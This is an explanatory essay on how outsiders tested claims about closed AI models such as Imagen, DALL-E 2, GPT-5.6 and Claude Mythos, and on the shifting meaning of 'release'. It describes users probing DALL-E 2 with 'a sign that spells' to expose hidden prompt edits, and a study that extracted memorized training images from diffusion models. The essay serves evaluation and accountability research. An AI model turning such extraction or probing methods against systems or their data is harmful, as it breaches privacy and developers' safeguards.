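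OpenAI used those months to improve its filters and monitoring, which protected people from misuse of DALL-E 2 but not of other models. Lawmakers took far longer to act. The British government proposed a criminal offence covering image generators designed for child abuse in February 2025, two and a half years after Stable Diffusion came out, and the EU's ban on nudification tools took more than four years. Google kept the general public waiting until 2024, which spared it some embarrassment and gave it time to add watermarks and filters. But it is hard to see how the wait reduced the total number of abusive pictures after August 2022, since people could already make them at home with Stable Diffusion.

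## How could outsiders check claims about a model they could not run?

When Google announced Imagen in May 2022, it claimed that the model drew better pictures than DALL-E 2. People outside the company could not run Imagen to check this, but they could read the paper, look at the pictures Google had published, or ask someone at Google to try a prompt for them.

### How Google compared the two models

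Part of Google's evidence was Imagen's FID, or Fréchet Inception Distance. To calculate it, researchers run a large batch of real photographs and a large batch of generated pictures through an image-recognition network, which turns each picture into a list of 2,048 numbers. They then compare the two batches:

$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

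Here $\mu_r$ and $\mu_g$ are the average lists for the real and the generated pictures. The matrices $\Sigma_r$ and $\Sigma_g$ describe how much the numbers vary within each batch and which ones rise and fall together, and $\mathrm{Tr}$ adds up a matrix's diagonal entries. If each picture had only one number, FID would be the squared difference between the two averages plus the squared difference between the two standard deviations. Identical batches score 0, so lower is better. A model that produced the same flawless picture of a dog every time would score badly, because real photographs vary much more.

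Saharia and colleagues picked 30,000 captions at random from COCO, a public collection of captioned everyday photographs, and used Imagen to generate an image for each. They reported an FID of 7.27, against 10.39 for DALL-E 2 (lower is better). Imagen was not trained on COCO, but it scored slightly better than the best model that was, which had an FID of 7.55. The DALL-E 2 figure came from OpenAI's own paper, so each company had tested its own model. Saharia and colleagues also acknowledged that FID does not fully match people's judgments of image quality.

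Google's researchers therefore also asked people to compare pictures, using DrawBench, a set of about 200 prompts in 11 categories that they had put together. Some prompts test colors ("A blue colored dog"), counting ("Five cars on the street") or position. Others use rare words or misspellings such as "Tcennis rpacket", or ask for a sign with specific text on it. For each prompt, a rater saw eight random pictures from each model and chose which set was of higher quality and which better matched the caption. Raters could also say they had no preference. Google used 25 raters for each category, or 275 in total. The raters preferred Imagen's picture quality in all 11 categories and its match to the caption in seven.

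The choice of prompts may have helped Imagen score higher on matching captions. One category came from a Reddit forum about DALL-E 2, and another from a critical paper on DALL-E 2 by Gary Marcus, Ernest Davis and Scott Aaronson. Imagen's lead was especially large for colors and text, two weaknesses that OpenAI had already reported in its own model. A different set of 200 prompts might have produced a smaller lead. The result for picture quality is harder to explain this way, since raters preferred Imagen in every category.

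Google's two comparisons also probably used different versions of DALL-E 2. The FID score comes from OpenAI's paper, which mostly describes the research version, while the DrawBench test used what Saharia and colleagues call "the public version".

In their acknowledgements, Saharia and colleagues thank three OpenAI researchers, Aditya Ramesh, Prafulla Dhariwal and Alex Nichol, for letting them use DALL-E 2 samples. So OpenAI's preview made Google's comparison possible. Google had put the DrawBench prompts online, but OpenAI could not have run the same test on Imagen without Google's help.

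Once OpenAI opened the DALL-E 2 API in November 2022, an outsider could at least have measured the model's FID by generating 30,000 pictures for about $600. Google didn't sell access to Imagen, so readers could only check the paper for errors. For example, raters chose Imagen's pictures over real photographs 39.5% of the time according to a table, but 39.2% according to the text beside it. The difference hardly matters, but only Google could say which number was right.

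### Critics who could not try it

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus doubted Google's claim that Imagen had a "deep level of language understanding". In *Horse rides astronaut*, published about a week after the announcement, he complained that Google would not let skeptics try the system. He had to rely on pictures in Google's paper and on examples that people with access had posted online.

Marcus's main example was the prompt "a horse riding an astronaut". Google's paper showed four attempts, all wrong. Other researchers suggested that the model had learned that horses are too heavy to ride people, or that something was odd about its training pictures. Then Behnam Neyshabur, a scientist at Google, got Imagen to draw the scene by wording the request differently. Marcus concluded that since Imagen could draw a horse on an astronaut, its failure with the plain wording had to be a failure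 to understand language. This is a good argument, but it depended on an experiment by an employee of the company he was criticizing.

A laboratory at Berkeley also had to ask for help, so it sent someone on the Imagen team a prompt for a red cone on a grey cube on a blue cylinder, with a green cube nearby. Imagen left out the grey cube and put the red cone on a blue cube. Marcus called his own analysis "science from the tea leaves Google deigned to share" and admitted it might be wrong.

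In *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley's Sharpest Minds?*, Marcus (2022) wrote in September that he had repeatedly asked Google to give scientists access, and that the company had not replied. Tristan Thrush, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, had offered to help Google test Imagen on Winoground and had heard nothing for almost four months. Winoground is a benchmark Thrush and others created to test whether models notice word order. Each example has two pictures and two captions that use the same words, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants", and the model has to match each caption to its picture. People got about 90% right, while the models Thrush's team tested did little better than chance.

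Marcus guessed that Google had tried Winoground and failed, and did not want to admit it. Google's silence is weak evidence for this, because a company that has decided to keep a model closed has little reason to answer such offers, however well the model performs. Winoground also tests whether a model can match existing pictures with captions, so someone would first have had to adapt it to a model that generates pictures. But only Google could have settled the matter, by publishing a result.

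By June 2025 Marcus no longer needed Google's permission to test its best image model, Imagen 4, and a press contact urged him to try it. He reported in *Image generation* that it was much better at writing text, but that it failed all four times to draw a horse riding an astronaut and got the Berkeley blocks wrong again. When he asked for a woman writing with her left hand and wearing a watch on her right that showed 3:20, the model put the watch on the wrong arm and showed the wrong time.

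Four attempts at one prompt are too few to give a reliable failure rate, and Marcus chose prompts he expected to be difficult. But anyone who doubted him could enter the same prompts and count the failures themselves. His results apply to the models of mid-2025, which Google and OpenAI have since replaced.

### A bet on five pictures

In June 2022 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, bet a reader called Vitor $100 that AI would soon be able to draw complicated scenes correctly. DALL-E 2 often drew everything in a prompt but combined them wrongly, for example by putting lipstick on an astronaut instead of a fox. Alexander thought slightly better models would fix this. Vitor thought it would take a real understanding of the world, which these models lacked.

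They agreed on five scenes:

- a woman in a library, in stained glass, with a raven on her shoulder that has a key in its mouth
- a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat, as an oil painting
- a child riding through a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail, as digital art
- an astronaut in space holding a fox that wears lipstick, as a 3D render
- a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball, as pixel art

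On 1 June 2025, the best image model either of them could use, directly or through someone else, would draw ten pictures of each scene. Alexander would win if, for at least three of the scenes, at least one of the ten pictures was correct in every detail. If they disagreed, the writer Gwern would decide.

These terms were generous to Alexander. If a model gets a scene right in a fraction $p$ of its pictures, its chance of at least one success in ten is

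$$1-(1-p)^{10}$$

For a model that is right only 10% of the time, this comes to 65%. If it is equally good at all five scenes, its chance of passing three or more is about 77%, so a model that usually failed could win the bet.

Instead of waiting three years, Alexander asked around for someone with access to Google's models, and after three months he had pictures from both Imagen and Parti, Google's other text-to-image model. He explained in *Open Thread 242* that a Google employee had asked for permission, run the prompts exactly as he requested, and sent him ten pictures for each. Alexander's one change to the prompts was to replace people with robots, because Imagen would not generate people. Even then, the system flagged surprisingly many of the prompts as safety violations.

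In September 2022 Scott Alexander announced the result of his bet in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. By his count, Imagen had passed three scenes (the cat, the llama and the basketball), Parti had passed two, and DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion had passed none. He thought Imagen had probably been this good before he made the bet, since Google had announced it in May.

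Readers objected that the pictures were not quite right. Edwin Chen, who ran a company called Surge AI that pays people to evaluate AI models, asked ten of its workers to judge each picture. Only the cat clearly passed, with nine of the ten approving the best version. They split evenly on the llama because some thought the bell was a globe, or that the robot was holding it. Nobody thought the robot with the basketball looked like a farmer, and most of the basketballs looked orange.

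Surge AI also had 20 people compare Imagen's pictures with new ones from DALL-E 2. They preferred Imagen for three scenes and DALL-E 2 for two. The proportion is similar to Google's seven categories out of 11, but five scenes are far too few to confirm Google's result.

The raters had only the pictures Alexander had published, four of the ten for each scene. Surge AI noted that the fox's lipstick might be visible in a sharper copy. Chen's team could make as many new DALL-E 2 pictures as it liked, but it could not use Imagen to make another picture of the fox.

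Alexander retracted his claim on 8 October, in a list of corrections on Astral Codex Ten, and let the bet run. Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* describes the later attempts:

| Scene | Imagen, September 2022, judged by Alexander | Same pictures, judged by Surge AI | DALL-E 3, January 2024, judged by Chen | Imagen 3, December 2024, judged by Alexander | GPT-4o, June 2025, judged by Alexander |
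|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raven with key | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Cat in top hat | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Llama with bell | Yes | Split | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fox with lipstick | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Farmer with basketball | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Scenes passed | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

As the companies opened their models, people could make the test pictures themselves. Chen's team generated the DALL-E 3 pictures in January 2024. About a year later, *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with imagen 3* tried the scenes on Imagen 3 and found the results fairly convincing. On 1 June 2025, one of Alexander's readers generated the winning pictures with GPT-4o, which got all five scenes right on the first try. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won, although the basketball still looked a little yellow.

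Vitor conceded but complained about how Alexander had handled the bet. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 390*, Alexander had adjusted the terms to suit the models' limitations, claimed victory and then retracted the claim, all without consulting Vitor. Alexander apologized. His earlier account of the win had said that "we agreed" to the use of robots.

### What the bet could prove

Marcus had criticized the 2022 test at the time. He wrote that five scenes are a tiny sample and that one good picture in ten is an easy standard for passing a scene. Alexander had also tried several models and highlighted the one that did best, which makes a lucky result more likely. Alexander accepted some of this but said he had claimed only "some evidence" of progress.

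They disagreed more sharply about Google's role. Marcus accused the company of giving a friendly writer exclusive access while ignoring scientists. Alexander replied that Google had not approached him and that he had begged for help until an employee agreed. Nothing suggests that he was wrong. Still, Google had allowed tests for someone optimistic about AI and had not answered Marcus or Thrush. If a company chooses which requests to grant, the published results can mislead even when nobody intends to deceive.

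When Alexander won in 2025, Marcus congratulated him in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* but denied that AI had mastered complicated scenes in general. He also pointed out that the five prompts had been public for three years, so OpenAI might have trained its model on them, deliberately or not. Alexander replied on Astral Codex Ten that GPT-4o also succeeded on new prompts of about the same difficulty.

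Marcus's tests partly support this answer. GPT-4o correctly drew a nightclub scene in which a scientist held a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top of it, a request much like the ones in the bet. It failed four times in a row on a longer request for five characters, including a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels. Alexander also reported that the model could not handle a much longer prompt. So the success in the bet was probably not just memorization, though only OpenAI could search the training data to make sure.

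### A service that changed in July 2022

People who could use DALL-E 2 had a different problem, because OpenAI could change the service while they were studying it. When the company began diversifying pictures of people on 18 July 2022, it did not explain how. Offert and Phan (2022) write in *A Sign That Spells* that users could reasonably have assumed OpenAI had improved the model or the way it generated pictures.

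The same day, the programmer and writer Andy Baio tried the unfinished prompt "a sign that spells". DALL-E 2 drew people holding signs with words such as "woman", "black" and "Asian". Baio concluded that OpenAI was adding these words to the end of some prompts. Normally the words would only affect how a person looked, but after "a sign that spells" the model treated them as the text of the sign.

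New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female' to some* (2022) reported that Richard Zhang of Adobe Research got similar results. A request for a person holding "a sign that says" produced a picture of a Black woman whose sign read "BLACK". In another test, Zhang asked for a stick figure in front of a sign and got a man with the caption "BLACK MALE". Jamie Simon, a researcher at Berkeley, told the magazine that coherent text rarely appears in generated pictures unless it is in the prompt.

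An OpenAI spokesperson then confirmed that the company modified prompts about people when the prompts left out race or gender. The system added these details "with weights based on the world's population". Users had therefore worked out the basic mechanism by writing prompts, without the model's weights, its code or any help from OpenAI.

Outsiders could not work out the full list of added words, or how often the system used them, from a few odd signs. New Scientist asked OpenAI for access to run its own tests, but the company refused.

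Outsiders also had difficulty checking OpenAI's claim that users were 12 times as likely to call the new pictures diverse. OpenAI did not publish the percentages, so the increase could have been, for example, from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%. After 18 July, outsiders could no longer generate pictures with the old settings, so they could compare the two versions only if they had saved enough earlier pictures.

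A researcher who asked DALL-E 2 for pictures of a "CEO" in August was testing both the model and the words OpenAI added to prompts, and might have concluded that the model was less biased than it was. Offert and Phan argue that OpenAI had fixed the user instead of the model. That describes the method fairly, but the pictures people received did become more diverse.

### Who could look for copied training pictures?

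In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Carlini, Hayes and colleagues searched the output of Stable Diffusion and Imagen for near-exact copies of training pictures. They could test Imagen because several of them worked at Google or its sister company DeepMind. The others were at ETH Zurich, Princeton and Berkeley.

They took captions of pictures that appeared many times in the training data, generated 500 pictures from each, and looked for near-copies of the originals. They also tried pictures that were unlike anything else in the training data:

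| | Stable Diffusion | Imagen |
|---|---|---|
| Captions of often-repeated pictures | 350,000 | 1,000 |
| Pictures generated from these captions | 175 million | 500,000 |
| Training pictures reproduced | 94, or 109 with a check by eye | 23 |
| Unusual training pictures tried | 10,000 | 500 |
| Unusual pictures reproduced | 0 | 3 |
| Who could repeat the test | Anyone with enough computing power | Only people with access to Imagen and its training data |

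Carlini and colleagues concluded that Imagen memorized more than Stable Diffusion. The test with repeated pictures exaggerates the difference, because they tried only the 1,000 most repeated pictures on Imagen, and a model is especially likely to copy those. The test with unusual pictures is better evidence. Imagen reproduced three out of 500, while Stable Diffusion reproduced none out of 10,000.

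The Imagen paper reported no problem with over-fitting, which means learning the training examples too closely instead of the general patterns. Carlini and colleagues quoted this statement and showed that the model had memorized individual pictures. Google deserves some credit for letting its researchers publish an unflattering finding about its own model. But outsiders could not have discovered this and cannot confirm it. The study shows copied pictures from Stable Diffusion next to the originals, including a portrait of the evangelist Anne Graham Lotz, but it shows none from Imagen because Google's training data was private.

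Carlini and colleagues suggest that Imagen memorized more than Stable Diffusion partly because Google had trained it on a smaller dataset. Yet they put Stable Diffusion's training data at 160 million pictures, while the Imagen paper lists about 860 million for Imagen. They may have made a mistake or tested a version of Imagen with different training data, but readers have no way to find out.

The study did not test DALL-E 2. From November 2022, an outsider could have generated 500,000 pictures through its API for about $10,000. But without the training data, they would not have known which captions to try, and could only have searched the web for the originals of any pictures that looked copied.

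### Evaluators with graded access

A developer can let selected outsiders examine a model before release without publishing the weights. AI companies now often do this to find out whether a new model has dangerous capabilities, such as helping with cyberattacks. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies should give these evaluators "appropriate" access, but the code does not define that term precisely.

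Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, proposed three levels in January 2026:

| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What the developer tells them | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Enter prompts and see the answers, sometimes with safety filters switched off | Basic facts, such as the standing instructions the model receives | A minor update or a low-risk model |
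| AL2 | Also fine-tune it and see some of its internal numbers | More detail, such as how the company ran its own tests | A large improvement in capabilities |
| AL3 | Also examine and change its internal workings in full | Full test reports and a way to search the training data | A major leap in capabilities, or a release that depends on the results |

The access levels were meant for language models, but they would also have helped with the disputes of 2022. An evaluator with AL1 could have repeated DrawBench, asked for a horse riding an astronaut, or counted the men in Imagen's pictures of surgeons. The words OpenAI added to users' prompts would probably fall under the basic facts, since they were part of the instructions that reached the model. Checking properly for copied training pictures would have required AL3, because an evaluator would need the training data.

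The main argument for deeper access is that evaluators who can only enter prompts may miss a dangerous ability. A model might refuse to help with an attack because it cannot do so or because it was trained to refuse, and fine-tuning can help evaluators tell which. The main objection is security, since evaluators could leak secrets and even limited access to a model's internal numbers can reveal its size and design. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of this risk by keeping the weights on their own computers, limiting what each evaluator sees, and using confidentiality agreements. But those agreements could also prevent evaluators from publishing enough for anyone else to check their work.

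Time is often a more basic limit. The European code recommends at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, two language models Anthropic released in 2025, had about a week. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators given one to three weeks can often find only obvious problems, because they lack time to design new tests or repeat failed ones.

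A longer evaluation has a drawback too, because the developer may keep changing the model while the evaluators work. The evaluators could spend 20 days on one version before the company releases another. They would then need access to both versions to find out whether their results still apply.

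## How do laboratories and reporters use the word "release"?

AI companies and reporters have used "release" to mean publishing a paper, giving chosen people access, opening a product to everyone, or putting a model's weights online. Most articles make clear which of these happened, but people often leave that out in lists, background paragraphs and later recollections. "Released" on its own suggests that anyone could use the model, even when very few people could.

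### What the word covered in 2022

Google Research was fairly precise about Imagen. It announced its decision "not to release code or a public demo", but didn't mention the weights. Android Central's *This adorable corgi isn't real* was just as clear. It said that Google had released a paper but not the source code, and warned readers, "You can't use it".

OpenAI used the word more vaguely. At the end of its DALL-E 2 page, it thanked 27 people for help and feedback "on this release". If OpenAI wrote this in April 2022, the release consisted of a paper, a gallery and a preview for about 200 people. But OpenAI edited the page after the paid beta began in July, so "this release" may mean the beta. Elsewhere on the page, OpenAI used more specific phrases, such as "previewing" and "available in beta". In *OpenAI's new DALL.E model turns your words into pieces of art*, TechRadar reporter Slater-Robins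 used "release" for the plan to give a few researchers access.

Late in 2022 the design magazine Creative Bloq wrote that Google had beaten Microsoft and Meta "to a public release" of an image generator, referring to the two invitation-only demos for drawing cities and monsters. The full article made clear how little Google was offering, since it called the demos "bizarrely specific" and mentioned a waiting list. But the phrase "public release" on its own might have led readers to think that Google had caught up with OpenAI, which by then let anyone sign up.

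The Decoder, a German AI news site, had earlier directed readers to a demo on the Imagen page, although Google had decided against a public demo. The site probably meant the page's menu of prompt words.

These are some of the wordings from 2022, sorted by what had happened:

| What had happened | Wording | What a reader might wrongly infer |
|---|---|---|
| Google published a paper | "release of a research paper" (Android Central) | The model came with the paper |
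| Google published a menu of sample pictures | "interactive demo" (The Decoder) | Visitors could run Imagen |
| OpenAI planned to admit chosen people | "release DALL·E 2 to select researchers soon" (Slater-Robins) | Everyone else would get it soon after |
| Google announced two narrow demos | "released limited features of the tool to the public" (Creative Bloq) | Anyone could try them that day |
| Anyone could sign up for DALL-E 2 | "now available without waitlist" (OpenAI) | The product had left beta |
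| Developers got an API | "now available in public beta" (OpenAI) | Developers could keep the model |
| Weights went online for anyone to download | "Release under CreativeML Open RAIL M License" (Rombach and Esser) | People could use the model for anything |

The first public release of Stable Diffusion is also easy to misdate. ETCentric published the headline "Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator" on 18 August, four days before the public could download the model.

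OpenAI used "available" in its post titles for the steps that let in the most people, but that word can mislead too. In September 2022 Scott Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that at least four more image models were now "available", and listed Imagen, Parti, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion with the month each was announced. Anyone could download Stable Diffusion, but Alexander had needed three months to persuade someone at Google to run his prompts on Imagen. His wording fits the terms of his bet, which allowed him to get help from someone with access, and he described the wait in the same post. But someone who copied only the list would think the public could use Imagen from May 2022.

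### Preview, beta and general availability

Software companies have names for the stages of opening a product to users. In a preview, a company shows a product that it may still change, often to people it has chosen. A beta is a test version, usually with more users, and general availability opens the product to any customer. These are the customary meanings, but each company defines its own labels.

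Google Cloud added a stage whose name seems to contradict itself, "General Availability (requires allowlisting)". An allowlist is a list of approved customers. Google used this label, along with "General Availability" and "Preview", to sort features in its documentation for Imagen on Vertex AI, written after Imagen 2 had come out. Businesses could use some features without asking, such as captioning a picture, but they had to fill out a request form to use the main feature, generating images from text.

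Approval could take a long time. In the Google Cloud forum thread *Access to Vertex AI Image Generation API*, a customer called Fantasaur wrote that they had submitted the access form "many weeks ago" and heard nothing. Neither sales support nor Google's startup program could help. Someone replied that image generation was in "Restricted General Availability", so Google decided who got access.

The same reply quoted Google Cloud's terms for early access, a stage before general availability. Under these terms, testers join by invitation, get no promise of technical support, and use features that "are not guaranteed to be released". Two sentences later, Google Cloud called these same features "early access releases", so it used "release" both for the access testers already had and for a later step that might never happen.

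The labels can also make a more restricted product sound more open. In late September 2022, anyone could sign up for DALL-E 2, which OpenAI called a beta. Imagen's image generator later reached a form of general availability, but customers still needed Google's permission.

One explanation is that these labels also indicate how far customers can rely on a product. Google Cloud's early access terms offer no service-level agreement, which is a contractual promise about matters such as how often a service will be working. A company can be ready to make such promises and still want to choose its customers. A business negotiating a contract would understand this, but a member of the public who reads "general availability" will reasonably expect to get access.

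### GPT-5.6 and its two debuts

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6, a family of three language models called Sol, Terra and Luna, on 26 June 2026. At first only about 20 partners could use them, because the US government had asked OpenAI to start with a small group. Earlier that month President Trump had signed an executive order creating a voluntary system for the government to examine advanced models for up to 30 days before public release. McNeal (2026) reported in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*, citing The Information, that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer".

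Reporters chose different verbs for OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6. Constantin (2026) used "releases" but gave the number of partners in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*. Moon (2026) used "launches" in *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6*. An Associated Press story published by ABC News emphasized the restriction in *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). All three headlines were accurate, but readers skimming them could have reached opposite conclusions about whether OpenAI had expanded or restricted access.

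McNeal, writing for the technology site Android Authority, used "release" in two senses in consecutive sentences. He wrote first that OpenAI "has just released" GPT-5.6, and then that the company "won't be releasing GPT 5.6 to the public initially". The sentences are consistent because the second is about the public, but "released" in the first can only mean that OpenAI had announced the model and begun sharing it with somebody. McNeal also warned readers straight away that it might be a while before they could try it.

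OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) used the word for both the limited preview and the broader release planned for later. OpenAI filed the post under "Release" and described a "phased release", which suggests that the release had begun, but it also promised to test the models with partners "before releasing more broadly". The post explained that only selected partners could use the models at first, through the API and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Just below this, it listed prices, such as $5 per million input tokens for Sol, which made the models look like products that any developer could buy.

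OpenAI opened the models more widely 13 days later, on 9 July, in ChatGPT, Codex and the API, and expected to reach all users within about 24 hours. Xinhua's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 AI model family* (2026) called this "general availability". *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public* (Moon, 2026) had reported on 8 July that OpenAI would open the models the next day.

Android Authority also covered the July opening. In *OpenAI's GPT‑5.6 models are here*, Schenck (2026) called it the models' "formal debut" and the June announcement "a little preview of what to expect". The website had therefore given readers two dates for the arrival of GPT-5.6, one in June, when about 20 organizations got access, and one in July, when everyone else did.

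### Claude Mythos, released and unreleased

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. It gave the model to organizations that maintain important software so that they could repair flaws before attackers found them. The program, Project Glasswing, had 11 launch partners besides Anthropic, including Apple, Google and Microsoft. More than 40 other organizations got access.

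Writers disagreed about whether Anthropic had released Claude Mythos Preview. Willison (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary* that "Anthropic didn't release their latest model". InfoQ titled its article *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026). Both described the facts correctly. Willison was thinking of readers like himself, who could not use the model, and InfoQ explained the restriction in its headline.

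Anthropic used the word both ways in its *System Card* (2026). It explained its decision "not to release Claude Mythos Preview for general availability", but a few pages later wrote that it had "decided to release the model to a small number of partners". It then called Mythos Preview the "most cyber-capable model we have released". On the Project Glasswing page, Anthropic described the model as "unreleased", according to Paath.online's *Claude Mythos Preview & Project Glasswing* (2026). In a separate risk report, Anthropic called it a "limited-release research preview".

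The number of partners is a poor guide to how many people could use a model. OpenAI first previewed DALL-E 2 with about 200 individuals, while Anthropic opened Mythos Preview to whole organizations, some with tens of thousands of engineers. If even a few of those organizations gave their security teams access, the "unreleased" Mythos Preview may have had more outside users than DALL-E 2 did in April 2022.

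Anthropic's staff had also been using Mythos Preview for six weeks. The company made an early version available internally on 24 February, after a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage its systems. The model was deployed without being released, so a reader who assumes that a model starts to have effects on its release date would overlook this internal use.

On 9 June Anthropic introduced two successors, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of security specialists and infrastructure providers. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. The details below come from the system card, from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* and from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026):

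| | Mythos Preview | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced | 7 April 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 9 June 2026 |
| Who could use it at first | Selected organizations | The public | Selected organizations |
| Safeguards against misuse | Anthropic monitored requests but did not block them | A weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered on some risky topics | Fewer than Fable 5 in some areas |
| Price per million tokens, input and output | $25 and $125 | $10 and $50 | $10 and $50 |
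| Anthropic's description | "gated research preview" | "safe for general use" | An upgrade to Mythos Preview |

Anthropic wrote that it was "launching" both new models, so readers could not tell from the verb alone that the public could use only one of them. The newsletter article *Behold Mythos!* also used "released" for both in its headline, but described Fable 5 as the public version.

Headlines about Fable 5 varied more confusingly. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) was carefully worded, because Fable 5 was comparable to Mythos but was not the model Anthropic had withheld in April. Fortune (2026) wrote in its headline that Anthropic was releasing "its first Mythos model to the public", and the South China Morning Post ran a Reuters story as *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026). Someone who saw only those two headlines might have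 concluded that the public now had the model Anthropic had considered too dangerous. On the same day, Bonifacic (2026) still called Mythos "unreleased" in *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model*. TechSpot added in the headline of *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026) that Anthropic was keeping Mythos restricted. It also reported that about 150 organizations had the earlier preview, well above the number Anthropic had named in April.

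Within days of Fable 5's release, the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using the two models, and Anthropic took both offline to comply. The Associated Press reported that, as of 26 June, the public had been without Fable 5 for two weeks. A closed model's release date marks only when access began, since the developer or a government can end access at any time.

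### Results from models that readers cannot use

Mythos Preview was the first model for which Anthropic published a system card without selling general access. The card is more than 200 pages long. In it, Anthropic reported that the model solved all 35 hacking challenges it was given from a public benchmark, in ten out of ten attempts. On CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks about known flaws in real software, it succeeded 83% of the time, compared with 67% for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best earlier model.

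A business that reads about the 83% score might expect it from the model it can buy, but the model on sale in April scored 67%. A reader might also dismiss the higher score because the model was "unreleased", and so underestimate what AI could already do, even though Anthropic's staff and the Glasswing partners were using that model every day.

Readers could still check some of the model's work without access to it. Anthropic's Nicholas Carlini described a flaw the company had found in the OpenBSD operating system, where it had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Willison searched OpenBSD's public records and found the repair, dated 25 March 2026, in the middle of code that was about 27 years old. Anyone can inspect a flaw and its repair, much as anyone could look at Imagen's sample pictures, but measuring how often the model succeeds requires running it many times.

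Other findings depended on information that only insiders had. Anthropic noticed that its models were improving faster than before, and concluded that this was due to human researchers rather than AI helping to build AI. Its most direct evidence came from interviews with the people who made the advances. Anthropic wrote that this was the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly", because the details were sensitive. It gave external reviewers more information.

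Companies also compare restricted models with each other. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol, it reported that the model was competitive with Mythos Preview on a hacking benchmark called ExploitBench while producing only about a third as much output. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI also claimed a lead over Mythos 5 in coding. Ordinary customers could not use any of these models that day, so the comparisons showed which company was ahead but did not help customers choose a product.

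### Who gains from the ambiguity

A company that announces a model but withholds it can get credit for both the model's abilities and its own caution. Willison called the claim that a model is "too dangerous to release" a "great way to build buzz", although he thought Anthropic's caution was justified this time. Google had a similar advantage in 2022. It could publish comparisons in which Imagen beat DALL-E 2, while OpenAI had to deal with millions of pictures and complaints about bias, and occasionally ban users.

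Withholding a model also costs money, so publicity doesn't fully explain why companies do it. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage to Glasswing participants and others when it could have been selling access to everyone. OpenAI publicly objected to the government's process, saying it kept good tools from people who needed them.

Reporters like the word for a simpler reason. "Releases" is short and sounds like bigger news than "describes" or "shows to a few customers". The people most likely to lose out are customers who plan around an announcement, as Fantasaur did, and then can't get access to the model.

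This is a small problem, because context usually makes the meaning clear. People understand that a film in "limited release" is showing in only a few cinemas, and "released to 20 partners" works the same way. Constantin, InfoQ, The Stack and Constellation Research all put the restriction in their headlines. Constellation Research wrote that OpenAI "releases GPT-5.6 in limited preview". McNeal warned readers in the first sentence that they would have to wait. Probably few people who read these articles looked for GPT-5.6 in ChatGPT that afternoon.

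Writers tend to make mistakes when they mention an older model in passing. The Associated Press story about GPT-5.6 covered OpenAI's restrictions carefully, but a background sentence described Anthropic as "publicly releasing" both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, when only Fable 5 had been public.

The blogger TheZvi wrote in *Claude Mythos* that GPT-2 was the only earlier model to start out "not being released for public use at all". That is wrong about GPT-2, because OpenAI published its smallest version at the start. It also leaves out Imagen, which Google withheld from the public in 2022. TheZvi may have been thinking only of leading language models, which would excuse the omission.

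Databases and product pages leave even less room for context. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lists a "launch date" of 7 April 2026 on its documentation page for the model, *Claude Mythos Preview*. The page also describes the model as a gated research preview, but anyone who copies only the date into a spreadsheet will leave out that restriction.

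## Which rules for counting a model as released exist, and what date does each give?

People who enforce a law, fill in a database or settle a bet need a rule for deciding when a company released a model. Depending on the rule, the release date of OpenAI's DALL-E 2 falls between February and September 2022, and that of Google's Imagen falls between May 2022 and early 2024. If a release requires downloadable weights, neither company ever released its model.

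The laws compared here took effect after 2022 and were not written for models like these. California's and New York's main AI laws cover only models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. Google trained Imagen's 64×64 stage on 256 TPU v4 chips, each of which can do at most about 275 trillion operations per second. Reaching the threshold at that speed would have taken

$$\frac{10^{26}}{256 \times 2.75\times 10^{14}} \approx 1.4\times 10^{9}\ \text{seconds}$$

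or about 45 years. Applying these laws to the events of 2022 only tests their definitions.

According to CalMatters, another California law has required developers since January 2026 to publish information about the training data of generative AI systems "released on or after January 1, 2022" and made publicly available to Californians. The law probably covered DALL-E 2 for the model's last few months, because OpenAI still offered it through its API until May 2026. The law treats release and public availability as separate conditions, which suggests that a company can release a system without opening it to the public.

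### Placing a model on the European market

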